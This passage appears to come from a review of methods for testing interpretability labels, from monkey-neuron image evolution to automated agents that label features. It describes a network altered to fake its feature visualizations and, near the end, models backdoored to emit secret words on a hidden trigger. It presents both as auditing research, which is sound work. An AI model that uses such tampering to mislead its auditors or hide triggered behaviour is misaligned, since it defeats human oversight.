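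It isn't always obvious whether a near miss should activate the unit. For "animal", a near miss could be an object made to look like an animal, such as a mug shaped like a cow. Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024), in *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, report that the human brain treats such objects as more animal-like than image networks do. Of the training schedules they tried, only explicit training on such objects gave the networks this bias. A unit that responds to the mug might deserve the label "looks like an animal", but a test set without lookalikes can't distinguish that label from "animal".

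### Whether features fire on new text that fits their label

Near misses test for false alarms, where a feature activates on inputs that don't fit its label. The generative score described earlier measures how often text written from the label activates the feature. In the SAEExplainer experiments, this happened only about half of the time, even with the best set of labels.

A failure in this test could mean that the label is wrong or that the feature misses many examples of a concept it otherwise tracks well. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without using labels. They gave a language model a feature's activating examples, asked for similar text, and checked whether the feature was active on it. Many features that looked easy to interpret often stayed inactive on the new text, even though people confirmed that it resembled the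 original examples. Across the seven kinds of autoencoder they tested, average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew.

That last result casts some doubt on the suggestion that larger dictionaries will supply missing features. A larger dictionary may well contain a feature for refusing harmful requests, but it may also split refusals among several features, each of which misses most of them. An auditor would then have to find and monitor all of those features.

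High activation rates on generated text don't always support a label. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained a model to write text that activates a given direction, and at least one of eight texts activated the target feature 89% of the time. But the model wrote from the feature's direction and was rewarded for matching it, without seeing a label. The result shows that readable text can activate most of the features, but researchers still have to check whether that text fits the label.

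## Generating inputs that no existing set contains

Near misses and crossed sets can only rule out alternatives that somebody has thought of, so they can miss a unit's strongest trigger, which may also be absent from every existing collection. Researchers can look for such triggers by generating new inputs and using the unit's activity to decide what to generate next.

### Evolving images with a neuron's firing

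Carlos Ponce, Will Xiao and colleagues introduced this method for neurons in the monkey's visual cortex in 2019. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, describe it in detail and test it on artificial networks. It needs an image generator, which is a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. The experiment then runs in a loop:

1. The generator turns 20 random codes into 20 images.
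2. The experimenter shows the images and counts the pulses the neuron fires for each.
3. A search algorithm uses the counts to propose 20 new codes. A genetic algorithm, for instance, keeps the codes with the highest counts, mixes them and adds small random changes.
4. The generator turns the new codes into images, and the loop starts again.

Researchers call a full run of the search an evolution. The search uses only the neuron's pulse counts, so the experimenter doesn't need to know how the neuron is connected or what it might respond to. Xiao and Kreiman used 500 rounds, or 10,000 images, which would take about 42 minutes at the pace Wang and Ponce used with their monkeys.

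The 2019 experiments produced images that strongly excited cells in V1 and in inferotemporal cortex. A monkey can't look at nearly enough photographs to check whether any of them could have excited the cells as strongly, so Xiao and Kreiman instead used units in image networks, including one that had learned to detect goldfish.

| Images tried on the goldfish unit | Highest activation |
|---|---|
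| 10,000 random photographs | 30.7 |
| All 1.4 million photographs in the collection | 40.6 |
| 10,000 images in one evolution | 72.4 |

The comparison was repeated for 100 units in each of 28 layers from seven networks. In 26 of the layers, the evolved images generally activated the units more strongly than the best of the 1.4 million photographs did.

An image that activates a unit more strongly doesn't necessarily change its label. The strongest of the 10,000 random photographs already showed goldfish, so anyone using them would have labelled this unit correctly.

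Xiao and Kreiman also started the search from ten different sets of random codes. The final activation usually changed by less than 10%, but the images looked different. In later layers, an image halfway between two of them tended to activate the unit less than either one, so a unit may respond strongly to several distinct kinds of image. A labeller who runs the search only once could miss some of them.

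Rose, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream*, ran about 250 evolutions at recording sites in two monkeys. They compared the final images with reference images they had picked because the site already responded strongly to them. The table gives, for each monkey, the share of evolutions in which the final images evoked significantly more firing than the reference images.

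| Area | Than the first round of images | Than the reference images |
|---|---|---|
| Border of V1 and V2 | 97% and 91% | 97% and 89% |
| V4 | 86% and 93% | 79% and 67% |
| Inferotemporal cortex | 71% and 83% | 61% and 55% |

Evolving images therefore helped most in early visual areas. In inferotemporal cortex, well-chosen existing pictures did about as well as evolved ones, or better, in roughly four runs out of ten. This broadly fits Lehky and colleagues' estimate that a few hundred photographs are enough to bring most neurons there close to their strongest response.

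The monkeys saw the same reference images repeatedly, and the median response to them fell by 2 to 7 pulses per second during a session. This decline could have decided some close comparisons in favour of the evolved images, but it can't explain the overall result, because responses to the evolving images typically rose by 16 to 55 pulses per second.

### How the generator affects the label

An evolution looks like an open-ended search, but it can only find images that the generator is able to produce. If $G(z)$ is the image made from code $z$, and $f$ is the neuron's response to an image, then

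$$\max_z f(G(z)) \;\le\; \max_x f(x),$$

where $x$ ranges over all possible images. The two sides are equal only if the generator can produce one of the neuron's best images. A generator can therefore cause coverage bias, just as a collection of photographs can.

Wang and Ponce measured this effect by running two generators on the same recording sites. DeePSim, which Rose and colleagues also used, tends to produce abstract textures but can reproduce a given photograph fairly well. BigGAN produces realistic pictures with an object in the middle, and tends to produce an object whatever picture researchers ask it to copy.

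The researchers ran both searches at once and mixed the two sets of images at random, so any drift in the recording affected both. They kept 154 of 170 paired runs, dropping those that were short or unstable. They counted a search as successful if firing rose significantly above its level in the first two rounds.

| Area | Texture-like generator (DeePSim) | Object-like generator (BigGAN) |
|---|---|---|
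| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferotemporal cortex | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

An experimenter using only BigGAN in V1 would have failed to improve on the starting images, and might have blamed the recording or called the cells unselective. Ten runs is a small number, and two of BigGAN's runs in V1 passed a looser statistical test, but DeePSim succeeded at all the same sites.

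Comparing only the generators' first images, before any evolution, would also have been misleading. BigGAN's evoked more firing than DeePSim's in all three areas, including V1, so an experimenter might have concluded that V1 cells prefer pictures of objects. After a few rounds of evolution, DeePSim's texture-like images caught up in V1 and V4, and they ended well ahead.

In posterior inferotemporal cortex, the two generators drove neurons equally well, but often with images that looked very different. At one site, BigGAN produced a bird-like animal on grass and DeePSim produced a brown curved surface, and both images evoked about the same firing. At another, BigGAN produced a dark, rounded object with an orange-red centre, while DeePSim produced a patchwork of colours with an orange-red patch in the same place.

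| Site | Likely label from BigGAN alone | Likely label from DeePSim alone | Label that fits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Bird | Brown curved surface | Curved edge, like the bird's neck |
| Second | Dark round object | Patchwork of colours | Orange-red patch |

A person looking at realistic pictures would confidently write a label like "bird", and only the second generator shows that the bird is unnecessary. However, each of these sites picked up signals from several neurons at once, so the two images could have excited different neurons. In that case, the part they share might be a coincidence.

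Wang and Ponce looked for shared parts across all their sites by mapping which regions of the evolved images best predicted the firing. The maps had a median correlation of 0.13 for two images from the same site and 0.004 for images from different sites. The images themselves were also slightly more alike within a site, with an average similarity of 0.414, compared with 0.397 across sites. Both differences are statistically reliable but small, so the bird and the orange-red patch are probably clearer cases than most.

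Evolution can also change how an experimenter describes a cell's tuning. The researchers changed the final BigGAN image in small steps in various directions and recorded the firing at each step. When evolution had raised firing a lot, 52% of the significant tuning curves had a peak and 12% rose or fell steadily. Otherwise, the figures were 25% and 36%. A steady slope may therefore be one side of a peak that the images didn't reach, much as the $x^2$ unit looks like a straight line to an experimenter who tests only one side of zero.

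Units in image networks responded differently from neurons in inferotemporal cortex. DeePSim's images produced higher activations than BigGAN's in every layer tested, even the final layer, which classifies objects. An experimenter who used such a network to choose a generator for the laboratory would have wrongly expected DeePSim's textures to work better everywhere.

### Feature visualization in image networks

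A researcher who has the whole network doesn't need to search by trial and error. The gradient, written $\nabla_x f(x)$, gives how much the unit's activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Starting from random noise, a program repeatedly adjusts the image in the direction that raises the activation:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \nabla_x f(x),$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. Erhan and colleagues introduced this technique, called feature visualization, in 2009. Without further constraints the results look like noise, so researchers add rules that favour smooth or natural-looking images. These rules affect the picture, as a generator does, and Gale and colleagues' volunteers could rarely find a common object in the results.

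Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether synthetic images help people predict what a unit will do. Volunteers saw reference images for a unit and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% with the unit's top-activating photographs. With only one reference image, the figures were 65% and 73%. Without reference images, volunteers did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

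Synthetic images were therefore useful, but less useful than photographs, which take much less work to obtain. The test somewhat favoured photographs, because the reference photographs and the new ones came from the same collection. If every strongly activating photograph in that collection shared some irrelevant property, volunteers could have answered correctly by matching on it. The new photographs also came from the extremes of the unit's activation range, so the scores don't measure how well people would do on pictures in between.

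In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) asked whether feature visualizations reflect how a network processes photographs at all. They first showed that somebody who controls a network can fake its visualizations. They added a small circuit containing a classifier that distinguishes photographs from partly formed visualizations with 99.5% accuracy. The circuit passed on the signal from a unit that detects feathers when the input was a photograph, and from a unit that detects donuts when it was a visualization. Anyone who visualized the altered unit would therefore see a donut. Doing this to every unit in the final layer cut the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

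The second test matters more because it used an ordinary network, and most networks have not been tampered with. For each class, such as "cat", it compared the activity that a visualization of the final-layer unit caused in earlier layers with the activity caused by photographs. Through the first two-thirds of the network, a cat visualization was about as similar to photographs of other things as it was to photographs of cats. The similarity to cat photographs rose only in the last third. The visualization therefore activates the cat unit mostly by a different route through the network than photographs of cats do.

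Geirhos and colleagues also proved that a researcher can infer almost nothing about the rest of a unit's behaviour from its highest and lowest points unless they already know a lot about the unit. Suppose two units both reach their maximum of 10 for the same orange and their minimum of 0 for the same grey square. Their visualizations would be identical even if one responded at 5.6 to a sunlit face and the other did not respond to it at all. The same argument applies to a label based on the few examples in a corpus that activate a unit most strongly.

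They recommend using feature visualization, alongside examples from a dataset, to form hypotheses but not to confirm them. Later work has tried to make the pictures more natural. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts the image until the activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as those caused by real images, instead of maximizing the activation. This removes many of the repeated patterns and odd colours, and volunteers found the results easier to understand. But for a unit inside the network, the real images are the patches that activate it most in an existing collection. The pictures will therefore tend to have the same gaps as that collection, which removes much of the reason for generating them.

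### Writing text to match a direction

Text is harder to generate this way because words, unlike pixels, can't be adjusted in small steps. De Schamphelaere and colleagues use the text-writing model mentioned earlier, which works from a direction in another model's activation space. Training rewarded the model according to how closely each passage's activations aligned with that direction. A researcher can check any passage by running it through the other model.

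For directions taken from the model's activations on new passages, a single generated text had an average match of 0.80, compared with 0.60 for the best text in 10 million tokens of web text, where 1 is perfect. In a similar test, each doubling of the corpus improved its best match by about 0.025. At that rate, the corpus would need to be about 250 times as large to reach 0.80.

The generated texts also made it easier to identify the concept behind a steering vector, which is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to push its output towards that concept. Another language model read eight texts and picked the concept from a list of ten. It was right 95.8% of the time with generated texts and 61.4% with corpus texts.

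For sparse autoencoder features, corpus text usually produced stronger activations than generated text, and it also led to better labels. The best of eight generated texts activated the feature more strongly than the corpus's strongest example for only about 30% of 512 features. Labels that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote from generated texts fitted 38% of new passages that activated the feature, compared with 71% for labels written from corpus text. Labels from generated texts were better at excluding passages that didn't activate the feature, so their main fault was being too narrow.

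De Schamphelaere and colleagues think this is because the generated texts resemble each other. The training rewards the single best match, so it does not push the model to find a feature's other triggers. Choosing the most varied of the generated texts did not eliminate the difference. The new passages came from a corpus, which may favour labels written from corpus text, but probably not by enough to explain a difference of 33 percentage points.

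For 6.5% of features, none of 64 attempts to generate an activating text worked. Eight attempts failed for 29% of features that concern lists and tables, but for only 0.1% of features that concern a topic. A language model that had seen corpus examples could write text that activated the features that had not responded, so they were not dead. A failed search is therefore poor evidence that a feature has no trigger.

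### Agents that design their own tests

Searching for the input that most strongly activates a neuron or feature produces examples but doesn't test a label. Language models can now produce examples and test labels. They can propose a label, generate inputs that could show it to be wrong, and revise it.

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) presents MAIA, an early system of this kind for image networks. It gives GPT-4V, a language model that can read images, tools to find a unit's top-activating photographs, generate new pictures from a description, edit existing ones and measure the unit's response. In an example from MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, MAIA added a bow tie to a picture of a face, and a neuron's response rose. The original and edited pictures form a minimal pair, which would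 be hard to find among existing photographs.

To check MAIA's labels against known answers, the researchers built 85 artificial neurons that respond to chosen concepts. In 73% of comparisons, human judges thought MAIA's label was closer to the truth than the label from MILAN, a system that labels units from photographs alone. They chose MAIA's label over one from human experts using the same tools in 53% of comparisons. For neurons in real networks, the researchers tested each label on generated pictures, which may have favoured MAIA because it had been able to experiment with such pictures.

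MAIA did best when it began with photographs and then tested its hypotheses on generated pictures, and worse when it had only one of the two. A better image generator also improved the labels, because the original sometimes failed to make the requested picture. If MAIA prompts the generator for a face without a bow tie and the picture still has one, the test result will be wrong.

Rott Shaham and colleagues also used MAIA to find neurons for classifying dog breeds. The network had been trained on pictures in which each of four breeds usually appeared against its own kind of background. MAIA was given only pictures with this bias, but it could generate others, and it picked 22 neurons that seemed to respond to a breed whatever the background. A classifier using those neurons was right on 83.7% of pictures with new pairings of breed and background, compared with 73.1% for the original network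 and about 70% for a classifier using 22 random neurons.

The researchers warn that MAIA still needs supervision because it draws conclusions from small samples and favours evidence that supports its existing hypothesis. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by making a similar agent test its own conclusions. The agent studies a network's score for a whole class, such as "teddy bear". It first concluded that the teddy bear score depended on educational settings. It then generated images of teddy bears with and without them, found that the high scores came from pictures of a child playing with the bear, and changed its conclusion. The agent can repeat this process for up to ten rounds and usually stops after two to four.

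Similar agents now label features in language models. SAGE, by Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), starts with four possible labels for a feature and writes text to test each one. Neuronpedia had labelled one feature as negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tried "won't" and "don't", which didn't activate the feature, and narrowed the label to "can't". Another feature responded to locks in computer code but not to "He turned the lock on the door."

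Han and colleagues tested SAGE on ten features in each of four layers of three models. On average, text written from SAGE's labels activated the feature 59% of the time, compared with 30% for Neuronpedia's labels. The gain was much smaller when they used the labels to predict activations on new text, where the average score rose from 0.64 to 0.71. A narrower label makes it easier to write text that activates the feature, even if the label leaves out some of the feature's triggers, so the prediction scores are a better measure of how much the labels improved.

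Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, score labels in a way that penalizes breadth more directly. A language model writes some prompts that fit the label and some near misses. If $A$ is the share of fitting prompts that activate the feature and $B$ is the share of near misses that don't, the score is

$$S = \frac{2AB}{A+B}.$$

A label with $A = 1$ and $B = 0.2$ scores 0.33, whereas a plain average would give it 0.6. On 100 features, the agent DAFI scored 91.4% and SAGE scored 78.3%. DAFI revises its labels using this same score, which may account for part of its lead.

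DAFI can also work without a corpus. It puts every token in the model's vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and records which tokens activate the feature. Labels that began this way scored 88.5% after revision, close to the 91.4% for labels that began with corpus examples. These tests will miss a feature that needs more context, such as the one active on "Tom" only after "Hello", unless the agent changes the template.

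These agents use too many tokens to run on every feature. DAFI uses about 758,000 tokens per feature, so a dictionary of 16,384 features would take more than 12 billion. The agents make more sense for the few features that an auditor plans to rely on. They are also still used on image networks, and *AnyBottle* (2026) gives a version of MAIA up to 25 rounds to label each concept.

### Whether synthetic triggers matter in ordinary use

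Critics object that a synthetic input may activate a unit in a way that never happens in normal use. The evolved image for the goldfish unit produced nearly 80% more activation than any of 1.4 million photographs, so the unit may never reach that level on a real picture. In their second test, Geirhos and colleagues found that a visualization can also activate a unit through a different path in the network than photographs do. A label based on such an image could describe a weakness of the network that is unrelated to its normal operation.

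This objection is strong against using feature visualizations as labels but weaker against synthetic inputs that resemble ordinary ones. An independent language model assigned slightly higher probability to De Schamphelaere and colleagues' generated texts than to the passages whose activations those texts imitated. A picture of a face with a bow tie is also ordinary. Such inputs may be missing from a probe set only because the set is limited.

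Defenders reply that synthetic inputs can reveal triggers that a corpus lacks, and that these matter if somebody might use them on purpose. De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested this with their add-ons that make a model produce certain secret words when its input contains a trigger. The trigger was either an ordinary word, such as "Norway", or a three-digit code. When texts were generated using the direction through which an add-on writes to the model, 85% contained some of the secret words if the trigger was a word, and 21% did if it was a code. Corpus search rarely found any of the secret words.

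Finding the trigger was harder. Given the direction that an add-on detects, 69% of the generated texts named the trigger word, compared with 49% of corpus texts. The 69% applies only if the auditor knows which way along the direction to look, and it falls to 35% otherwise. None of the generated texts named a three-digit code, while 5% of the corpus texts did, and an attacker would probably choose something like a code. The reply is right that synthetic inputs can expose hidden behaviour, but they can still miss what triggers it.

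A researcher can often settle the objection for a particular unit by testing natural inputs with and without the suggested property. If an evolved image suggests "curved edge", photographs of jugs and door handles should activate the unit, and photographs of birds with the neck hidden should activate it less. If the jugs and handles don't activate it, the evolved image shows what can drive the unit but not what usually does. Even if they do, the researcher still needs a random sample of ordinary inputs to find out how often the unit is active, because a search for strong triggers doesn't measure how common they are.
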